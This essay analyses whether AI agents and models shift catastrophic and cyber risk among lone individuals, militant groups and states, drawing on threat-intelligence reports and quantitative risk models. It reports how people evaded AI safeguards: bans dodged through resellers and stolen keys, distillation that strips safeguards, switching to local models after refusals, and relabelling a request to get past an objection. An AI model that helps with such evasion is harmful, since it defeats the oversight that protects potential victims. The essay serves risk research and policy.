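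Anthropic bases its attribution of GTG-20006 on a Russian-speaking operator, methods and targets that resembled those of Russian state espionage, and evidence consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments have linked that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had also described one of the campaign's techniques, exploiting hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026. Its description supports the claim that the activity happened, but is weaker evidence of who ordered it. Anthropic also published technical indicators that other investigators could check.

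A third case shows how difficult attribution can be. GTG-10007 was an espionage operation run by Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates in Hunan. They targeted about 50 organisations, and one of their AI systems found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in one month. The material they collected matched the interests of state intelligence, but Anthropic did not identify a government sponsor. The students may have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building a reputation to get a job.

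All three operations aimed mainly to obtain information, and none is known to have caused deaths. They are good evidence that AI can help governments spy on more targets, but much weaker evidence that it will help them kill large numbers of people.

### What AI gives an expert

A state programme already employs people who know which questions to ask, so AI may add little to what they can do eventually, while helping them do it sooner and pursue more projects at once. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing who governments targeted, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which now completes thousands of investigations a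 month with an AI assistant.

Military researchers have used Claude in similar ways. Anthropic describes a user, probably associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, who worked with Claude on an anti-torpedo system. Claude drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, then critiqued it as a hostile reviewer would so that the user could improve it. Another user, linked to Chinese military research institutions, built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. That user went through 12 versions and changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Both projects could have been done without AI, but probably more slowly.

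AI can shorten a state weapons programme only to a limited extent if most of the programme's time goes into physical work. Suppose planning, reading and data analysis take up 30 percent of the time, and AI makes them three times as fast. The programme then takes 80 percent as long as before. Even if AI did all of that work instantly, the programme would still take 70 percent as long. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to speed up parts of biological weapons work while experimental obstacles remain significant.

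AI developers have become less willing to say that their models cannot help experts. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can't give the same assurance for current ones. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company said it could not rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes, and warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out the next level of danger with existing tests.

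Anthropic went further in June 2026 than in its February statement, which only acknowledged uncertainty. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the document that describes the models' abilities and risks, said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The two judgements are compatible, because a model can save an expert team a great deal of time and still be unable to help it make something new. The June statement is a prediction from tests and expert judgement, and it does not report that any government has used the model to build a weapon.

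The closest thing to real-world evidence is five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In one, researchers planned work at a military institute to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The other two concerned venoms and toxins, and in one of them the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports.

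All five projects could have peaceful uses, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. According to The Next Web, Klein told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Anthropic's filters confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

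These cases show that scientists linked to governments want American AI models and will evade restrictions to use them. They give almost no evidence of how often such research contributes to a weapon. The Soviet example also shows that a scientist's sincere belief in a project's peaceful purpose is very weak evidence that the project is peaceful.

### Four routes to a capable model

A government can build its own model if it has enough chips, electricity and skilled engineers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and China has responded by supporting its own chipmakers and AI developers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Chinese companies are still short of computing power, and American models keep important advantages on many tests, but firms such as DeepSeek remain competitive. North Korea, the state that the United States most clearly accuses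 of having an offensive biological programme, would find it much harder to build its own model.

Open-weight models are also available to poorer governments. A state can run one on its own network and train it further on secret data. One of the Chinese military researchers in Anthropic's report used Claude and also ran another model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

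Distillation, which means sending a hosted model huge numbers of requests and training another model to imitate its answers, can narrow the gap with the best closed models. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic first disclosed such copying in February 2026, and says it has since detected further unauthorised campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic's own research suggests that a copied model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects.

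The accused developers are companies, and their campaigns do not prove that a government weapons programme exists. Anthropic also competes with them, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. The Next Web notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims made in an American intelligence advisory. A government could still benefit from the copies by requiring a company to cooperate or by downloading a model the company has published.

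A government that stole a model's weights would have the original model without the filters that run on the provider's computers, though it would still need powerful hardware to run it. Anthropic describes a criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach one of its unreleased models, without success. A national intelligence service would be a much more serious threat because it can recruit employees as well as attack computers, which is why researchers have proposed security levels for model weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI secrets while working with Chinese companies. The case shows what an insider can reach, although the files concerned Google's chips and data centres rather than model weights.

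Despite these alternatives, many researchers linked to governments still used Claude through resellers and false accounts. The chikungunya researchers were among dozens of scientists who had access to Claude through one such platform. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and later began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. The scientists may have wanted a better model than they could get at home, or may have found Claude convenient. Using Claude left records that an American company could examine, whereas using a model on a government's own computers would not have.

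## AI agents in place of members and staff

Organisations can attempt things that individuals cannot, partly because they have more people. If AI agents could do those people's work, one attacker might match a militant group or a government laboratory, and it would matter much less which kind of actor was behind a plot. This idea is easiest to test in hacking, because almost all of the work happens on a computer.

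### One hacker, many victims

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a small group, who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and look for ways deeper into victims' networks. Amazon's investigators say so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers.

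AI let the attacker, who was still not very good at hacking, produce as much as a team. The attacker broke in through weak passwords and exposed login pages. The AI services produced accurate commands, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan, could not repair tools that failed, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

More recent attackers have relied on AI agents, which are models connected to other software so they can carry out tasks with many steps. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents at work. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carried a Reuters report. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.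 When the agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and worked for hours on how to exploit it.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign had cost about 5,000 dollars, or 50 dollars for each successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that the cost is unconfirmed and that it is hard to tell which models the hacker used. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. If the cost estimate is roughly right, an attacker can afford to fail at eleven websites out of twelve, a failure rate that would be too expensive for someone paying a team of skilled staff.

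Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist carried out a similar attack on European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a search service, with tens of millions of entries, where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. This could endanger many people, but it falls far short of causing mass deaths.

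### Jobs that still need people

AI is most useful as a substitute for people who research, write code, translate or plan, and one person can now run many such tasks at once. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a single account belonging to a French advertising company. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, more than a small team of writers could have produced, but hardly anyone seems to have read them.

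Some work still needs a person, even in a fully online business. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It also hired real people for live video calls and social media follows, about one for every three AI profiles. An attacker could likewise hire strangers for separate tasks without telling them the purpose, much as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders probably did with ordinary members. Fewer people would then understand the plot, but someone might still become suspicious.

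Buying restricted goods is partly desk work. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find middlemen, write to suppliers in three languages and collect prices for tenders of roughly 40 items each, which is much of a purchasing clerk's job. But companies still had to agree to sell and ship the goods, and any of them could have asked who the final customer was.

Laboratory work is harder for AI agents to replace. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory with the minimal cost of starting to use an AI model. The poxvirus grant application that Claude drafted in about an hour relied on an existing high-containment laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only about one in twenty beginners completed the core tasks, even with both a laboratory and AI.

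Someone also has to transport and release a physical weapon. With AI agents, an organisation planning a mass-casualty attack might need fewer analysts, translators and programmers, but it would still need technicians, buyers and attackers. A lone person would have to do all those remaining jobs.

### A year of banned accounts

The individual cases are striking partly because investigators chose striking ones. Guru and colleagues looked at a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, so this sample was not random either. They recorded 13,873 uses of ATT&CK techniques.

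Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential damage. They added these elements instead of multiplying them, so an account could score well above zero even if it had no known victim or no clear intent to cause harm. The scores help defenders decide which accounts to examine first.

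The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Nearly all the growth seems to have been in the medium category. According to the personal blog jcmunera, fewer than 1 percent of the 793 accounts in Verizon's analysis of Anthropic's data had a high or critical rating.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It would explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement, but possible for a company that was building new detection systems during the year. Newer models could also have raised scores by contributing more to each request, even if the users had not changed.

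Some evidence suggests that users did change. Searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves of the year, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent. Guru and colleagues see this as a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but the shift is small, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used AI to help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, while 560 used it to develop malware. The 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and moving between computers was the strongest sign of a high-risk user of any technique.

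The study's most relevant result for the three kinds of actor is that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. Skill is one ingredient of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. This is what one would expect if AI let unskilled people do dangerous things.

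How the accounts were selected could also have weakened the correlation. If Anthropic tends to notice users who are either highly skilled or doing something especially harmful, the data would largely exclude unskilled users who do little harm, and would show a weaker link between skill and danger than exists among all malicious users. The most skilled users may be missing too. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring.

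Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) suggests that AI has added less so far. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example, and the median technique had 55 such examples. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". This fits the idea of AI as extra labour, since most employees also do familiar work. But Verizon used Anthropic's data, so its analysis does not independently confirm Anthropic's.

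Anthropic chose the accounts, designed the score and applied it to misuse of its own product. The study also covers only hacking, so its finding that skill and risk are weakly linked may not hold for biology, where some lab work is beyond beginners.

### Why orchestration matters

Guru and colleagues attribute the top score of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, to orchestration, which means linking the stages of an attack so that the results of one determine what happens in the next.

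In a hacking team, one person may look for weak systems, another break in and a third sort the stolen data. Someone also has to coordinate them by passing information between them and deciding what to do next. A hacker who asks a chatbot for help with each stage separately still does this coordination, and needs to understand the answers well enough to do it. Agents can take over much of it if the hacker runs the model inside software that gives it tools, saves what it finds and uses its results to start the next step. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for this kind of coordination, so two attackers can look alike in it even when only one of them has automated that work.

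This explanation relies heavily on a single campaign, which Anthropic scored using its own judgement of what is dangerous. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the method had since spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that anyone can download software that provides much of the necessary structure.

More automation does not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. Where agents did the stealing, people still chose the targets, reviewed what was stolen and decided how to make money from it. AI agents mainly reduce the effort each attempt takes, which makes more victims worth attacking.

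### Affiliates and students

Anthropic's September 2026 report found that the sophistication of a cyber operation no longer shows who is behind it. In two of the report's cases, the actor falls somewhere between an individual and an organisation.

The first involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They seemed to work separately, with their own tools and routines, but Anthropic considers them part of the same operation. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attacker used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

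If each affiliate can now do most of the technical work with agents, the collective has less to offer as an employer. It may still be useful because a familiar name probably makes a threat to publish stolen data more believable, and because criminals still need buyers for what they steal. None of this requires a commander, so the affiliates are more like self-recruited individuals sharing a brand than a directed group.

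The second case is GTG-10007, the espionage operation with operators in Hunan. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes its search for new software flaws as the work of two Chinese undergraduates, but in Anthropic's own account the students were two of several operators. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, so these were not beginners whom AI had turned into experts.

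Their operation was organised much like a small agency, with separate workflows for finding flaws in security products, studying foreign government networks, developing malware and carrying out intrusions. A lead agent divided tasks among many others, and saved records let the operators resume a campaign where they had stopped. Thirteen more agents collected military and government documents on a schedule, even when no operator was present. A few years earlier, an investigator who saw so many activities running at once might reasonably have assumed that an office full of staff was carrying them out.

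The three categories remain useful because they depend on who makes the decisions, not on how many people do the work. Persuading or arresting the Hunan students could end the operation if they acted on their own, but a ministry that had hired them could replace them. Because the quality of the hacking now reveals much less, investigators have to look for payments, orders and a consistent choice of targets, which can take longer to find.

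### Twenty accomplices or one provider

Replacing accomplices with AI also changes who can expose a plot. If a hosted model replaces 20 people, the attacker has 20 fewer possible informants, but the model's provider can see the requests. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can see the requests.

Adding a provider to the earlier illustration of secrecy allows a comparison of these arrangements. Suppose the provider exposes 20 percent of plots, for example because it has an 80 percent chance of having a usable record, a 50 percent chance of recognising the danger and a 50 percent chance of alerting someone who acts in time. The figures are invented and leave out the attacker's own mistakes.

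| Who helps the attacker | Chance that none of them exposes the plot |
|---|---|
| 20 accomplices at 5% risk each | 36% |
| 20 accomplices at 1% risk each | 82% |
| A hosted model | 80% |
| A hosted model and 8 accomplices at 5% each | 53% |
| An open-weight model and 8 accomplices at 5% each | 66% |
| An open-weight model alone | 100% |

An attacker who replaced accomplices with a hosted model would gain a lot of secrecy if the accomplices were careless, but none if they were disciplined. The provider would have to expose 64 percent of plots to match the risk of exposure from 20 careless people, but only 18 percent to match the risk from 20 disciplined ones. If eight people must stay to do the physical work, they account for most of the remaining risk.

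An AI provider can be a better witness than an accomplice in some respects. It has no loyalty to the attacker, and it may have an exact record of weeks of work, while an accomplice may have seen only one part of the plan. When Anthropic investigated influence operations, it could often see campaigns while people were still preparing them, whereas social media companies usually see them only after publication.

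But a provider may not recognise misuse in what it sees. No single conversation on the fake dating apps revealed the deception, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. Each of the Moscow buyer's requests was mundane on its own. A human accomplice who knew the purpose of either scheme would have recognised the work as part of it. Even a provider that notices something may not report it, as happened with OpenAI before the attack in Tumbler Ridge.

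Attackers can also make the record misleading or incomplete. The French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. The virologists in Anthropic's chikungunya case reached Claude through a service that did not store the content of requests. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic now keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to look for misuse, but cannot do the same for a competitor's model.

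An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids these records but may get less capable help. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports on a campaign that the security company Acronis attributes to one Taiwanese operator, who targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to look for or exploit security flaws, so the operator turned to weaker models that ran locally. The operator also rented computing power, so another company had at least a customer record.

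Acronis discovered this operator through a misconfigured server, without a tip from an accomplice or AI provider. The server held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories and victims' data. Amazon's investigators found the Russian-speaking criminal's plans on a publicly accessible server, and Fagerland found his hackers by searching for AI systems left exposed by their owners. Agents that work for days need target lists, instructions and a record of what they have tried. A lone hacker can therefore build up the kind of written records that Shapiro found in terrorist organisations, with nobody else to notice that they are unprotected. These cases probably exaggerate how often such mistakes happen, because more careful hackers may leave nothing for investigators to find.

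### Leaders who need fewer followers

Followers can betray a leader, but they can also restrain one by refusing to take part. Suppose a leader needs 50 people for an atrocity and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 agree is about 0.5 percent. If AI reduced the number needed to five, the chance that all agree would be about 59 percent, and probably higher in practice because the leader could choose the five most loyal.

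Leaders would also have less need to trust outsiders. An AI model could have answered some of the questions that Aum's inner circle needed a microbiologist to answer, although it could not have grown the bacteria. This matters for both directed groups and governments. A self-recruited individual gains skills from AI but has no followers to replace.

The closest case in Anthropic's report involves propaganda. A Russian-speaking manager in the Central African Republic used Claude to help run a local radio operation that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence. Claude drafted contracts requiring employees to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The manager then had it score their articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. The operation still needed staff, but AI helped the manager control them. Such use could weaken the restraint that followers provide, even if their number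 stays the same, because a leader can identify reluctant ones sooner. All Eyes on Wagner, an outside investigative group, first alerted Anthropic to the operation.

A hosted model can also refuse an order. Claude refused to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces, so the manager turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the staff scores, the manager gave the weighting a neutral label and carried on. A leader with an open-weight model could retrain it to stop objecting, but the people who have to make, transport and release a weapon could still refuse.

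## Estimating which structure carries the most risk

Self-recruited individuals are numerous, directed groups have practice and governments have the most capable staff. One way to weigh these advantages against each other is to break the danger into four numbers and multiply them:

Expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success × chance of escaping detection × deaths if successful

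Expected deaths are an average over many imagined years, most of which may pass without an attack. The chance of success is the chance that the attack would work if nobody stopped it, which avoids counting police work twice.

### How each actor scores

Individuals score highest on number of attempts because there are so many of them. Governments score lowest, partly because they fear retaliation. This comparison requires "attempt" to mean the same thing for every actor. A count that includes everyone who tries to obtain a poison will show more attempts, and fewer deaths per attempt, than a count limited to serious efforts at mass killing.

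Governments score highest on success and individuals lowest, with directed groups in between. Groups score worst on avoiding detection, because any member can inform on the others and because groups, unlike governments, have no protection from the police.

Governments can also cause the most deaths, because they can improve a weapon over many years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes Soviet work on agents that were more virulent, more resistant to treatment and harder to diagnose. But it finds no evidence that any state programme directly tried to make a weapon that could threaten humanity's survival.

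The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Chance of escaping detection | Deaths if successful | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Groups | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 16 |
| States | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100,000 | 225 |

States attempt an attack only once in 200 years, yet they account for 93 percent of the expected deaths.

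### Total risk and added risk

Now suppose that AI raises each actor's chance of success and changes nothing else.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Expected deaths with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 70 | 69.3 |
| Groups | 0.01 | 0.03 | 48 | 32 |
| States | 0.5 | 0.6 | 270 | 45 |

States still pose the greatest total risk, but individuals now pose the greatest marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds. A health ministry needs to know the total risk to decide how much medicine to stockpile, while an AI developer deciding whether to release a model has more reason to consider the marginal risk.

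The individuals' lead depends on the assumption that AI makes them a hundred times as likely to succeed. If AI made them only ten times as likely to succeed, the deaths they are expected to cause would rise from 0.7 to 7, and that increase of 6.3 would be the smallest of the three. With the other numbers unchanged, AI would have to multiply their chance of success by about 47 for their increase to exceed the groups', and by about 65 for it to exceed the states'.

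With the hundredfold improvement, individuals succeed most often, about once every 14 years, compared with once every 208 years for groups and once every 370 years for states. Most people would then see individuals as the main threat, even though states would account for most of the expected deaths.

### Small gains over many steps

AI could improve an attack's chance of success a hundredfold, even though trials with novices have found much smaller improvements, because an attack has many steps and the improvements multiply. If AI makes each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes 1.4^5, or about 5, times as likely to succeed. With ten steps the increase is about 29-fold, and with 14 it is more than a hundredfold.

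The steps of a real attack are correlated because the same person or team carries them all out. Suppose an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 70 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from 3 to 17 percent. At the other extreme, careful and well-trained people succeed at every step and everyone else fails at the first. The chance of completing all five then rises from 50 to 70 percent, which is only a 1.4-fold improvement. A model's mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, and a step that already works 90 percent of the time has little room to improve.

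AI may also help with a step that was not holding attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Chatbots write such messages well, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count fell suddenly after March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that offered free web addresses. Writing the messages was probably not the main obstacle, although criminals may also have been slow to adopt the new tools.

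The number of steps also affects which actor is the most likely attacker. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled this for biological events in *Who Should We Fear More*. They assumed that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones and that power improves the chance of success at each step. In their model, the most likely attacker was a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly became more likely as the number of steps fell.

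A simplified calculation illustrates why. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of passing each step and an individual has a 30 percent chance. The state is three times as likely to pass one step, 27 times as likely to pass three and about 59,000 times as likely to pass ten. Individuals would need about 59,000 times as many attempts to match the state's successes over ten steps. If AI or a commercial service took over seven of those steps, individuals would need only 27 times as many.

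According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson argue that disgruntled students and amateur biologists together already make up most of the danger. Their abstract supports this only if the chain of steps is short. Montague adds that they say a single step much harder than the others might invalidate their conclusion. If nearly every individual fails at that step, making the other steps easier barely increases the risk.

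### A few attacks cause much of the harm

The formula uses one figure for deaths, but death tolls vary widely between attacks. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, which killed an average of about four people each. The September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749, or about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme events are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

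In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether September 11 had been a statistical fluke. They took records of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, removed September 11, drew thousands of random samples from the rest and fitted curves to the attacks that had killed at least ten people. Depending on the curve, they estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance that the period would include at least one attack as large as September 11, although the largest remaining attack had killed only about 500 people.

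In their main fit, an attack's chance of killing at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−1.4, so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. If the curve holds exactly, the deadliest 1 percent of attacks with at least ten deaths cause about 27 percent of the deaths from such attacks, and the deadliest 10 percent cause about half.

International attacks have an even heavier tail, with an exponent of about −0.93. An attack ten times as deadly is only about 8.5 times as rare, so attacks that kill thousands contribute more deaths in total than attacks that kill hundreds. If the curve continued indefinitely, the average death toll per attack would be infinite. The size of the population keeps it finite, but it still depends heavily on attacks larger than any that have happened.

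We can therefore learn little about the worst case from a short record. Clauset and Woodard could not statistically rule out any of three curves, yet the estimates for an attack the size of September 11 differed threefold, and they would differ even more for an attack ten times as large. A quiet period is also weak evidence that the risk is low. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a 61 percent chance of not happening in 50 years, and a 96 percent chance of not happening in four, roughly how long ChatGPT has existed.

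In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard suggest that the frequency of much less severe attacks may give accurate estimates of how often large ones occur. This is reasonable if the same processes produce both. It is less convincing for attacks using a contagious disease, which can spread and kill people far from the original attack, whereas a bomb can kill only those nearby. Chemical and biological attacks of any size are also rare in the data. The method assumes that the processes behind terrorism stay the same, which may not be true if AI changes what attackers can do. It also does not distinguish between kinds of attacker.

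Heavy tails can change the ranking in the invented example. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks by individuals kill 1,000 people, but the other starts an epidemic that kills a million. The average death toll per successful attack rises from 1,000 to about 11,000. With AI, individuals would then cause about 770 expected deaths a year, far more than the states' 270. Almost all the difference comes from an attack that would happen about once in 1,400 years.

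### More attackers or worse attacks

In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished between AI that lets more people cause harm and AI that makes the worst possible harm more severe. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes the first as spreading known skills to more people and the second as extending what the most skilled can do.

The two effects change different terms in the formula. Spreading skills increases the number of attempts and the chance of success, mostly for actors who could do little before. Raising the ceiling increases the deaths from a successful attack, and actors who already have laboratories and experts are best placed to benefit. In the example with the hundredfold improvement, suppose AI also doubled the deaths from a successful state attack to 200,000. Expected deaths from state attacks would rise from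 225 to 540. That increase of 315 would be more than four times the increase of 69.3 for individuals.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda make a similar distinction for hacking, between tools that allow less skilled people to attack and tools that make new kinds of attack possible. They add that the harm also depends on who adopts a tool. A tool that appeals to capable actors who want to do great damage is more worrying than one that appeals mainly to petty criminals.

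A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, attributes most catastrophic biological risk to terrorists, because many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. This is one writer's judgement, and it depends on the technology spreading. If AI mainly helps experts design more harmful weapons, the case for ranking terrorists first is weaker.

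The two effects can also occur in sequence. A government might use AI to develop a more dangerous weapon, and the knowledge might later leak to people who could not have produced it themselves. One of Righetti's scenarios includes both AI that discovers new dangerous viruses and AI that helps people find existing sensitive information.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published a model in December 2025 that estimates the risk from different kinds of attacker. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They measure damage in dollars instead of deaths, and count an attack as successful only if it gets past the victim's defences.

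The model has nine scenarios, each with an attacker from a five-level scale published by the research institute RAND. At the lowest level, an amateur with several days and at most 1,000 dollars tricks a business into paying an invoice to the wrong account. At the third level, about ten professionals with around a million dollars hold a company's data to ransom. At the highest level, a leading state's best hackers steal aircraft and missile designs. The attackers at the lower and middle levels are all criminals, so the model is more informative about individuals and states than about militant groups.

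Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They estimated a single scenario, ransomware against a small company, judging how AI systems that could solve progressively harder hacking problems would each change the numbers in the formula. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. One scenario required 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts.

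With the AI models available in October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for the amateur. Losses fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage, apparently because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. A government can stop using a tool that slows its hackers down, so the fall for espionage probably comes from the estimation method. Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers.

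This result is only weak evidence that the attacker's level doesn't matter, because eight of the nine scenarios rely only on simulated experts. In the one scenario where people also gave estimates, they expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards and that defenders don't improve in response. They acknowledge that their model probably handles rare, extreme losses poorly, and they advise against using its exact figures to make decisions.

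Their choice of scenarios also makes it harder to rank actors. They excluded amateurs who attack critical infrastructure, because amateurs generally can't do this at present. But AI would increase the risk from individuals most by making such attacks possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues recognise that multiplication fails in these cases. If there are no attacks without AI, any multiple of that number is still zero, so someone has to estimate the number of attacks with AI directly.

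### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, modelled the risk that individuals or groups of up to five people would deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He divided potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science degrees and 200 million others. For each category, he estimated how many could make a virus without being stopped and how many of those would try in a given year. He gave people with doctorates a rate of 0.3 per million, ten times the rate for science graduates. He estimated that a fifth of attacks would grow into an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths.

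On these assumptions, about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack without AI, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year. Righetti then assumed that AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers to plan. The number of capable people rises elevenfold to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold to about 1 percent a year. The risk probably rises less because most of the newly capable people are non-specialists, who Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no improvement this large with models from mid-2025, although it tested different tasks.

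Six experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had seen his analysis first, so it is not independent confirmation.

Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000, and the reviewers' from 2,000 to 8,000. These are middle values from very wide ranges. His 90 percent range without AI runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the logarithms of the possible values follow a bell curve, the average is about four times the middle value, or roughly 9,000 deaths a year. The formula requires the average, which can be much higher than the middle value when harm is heavy-tailed.

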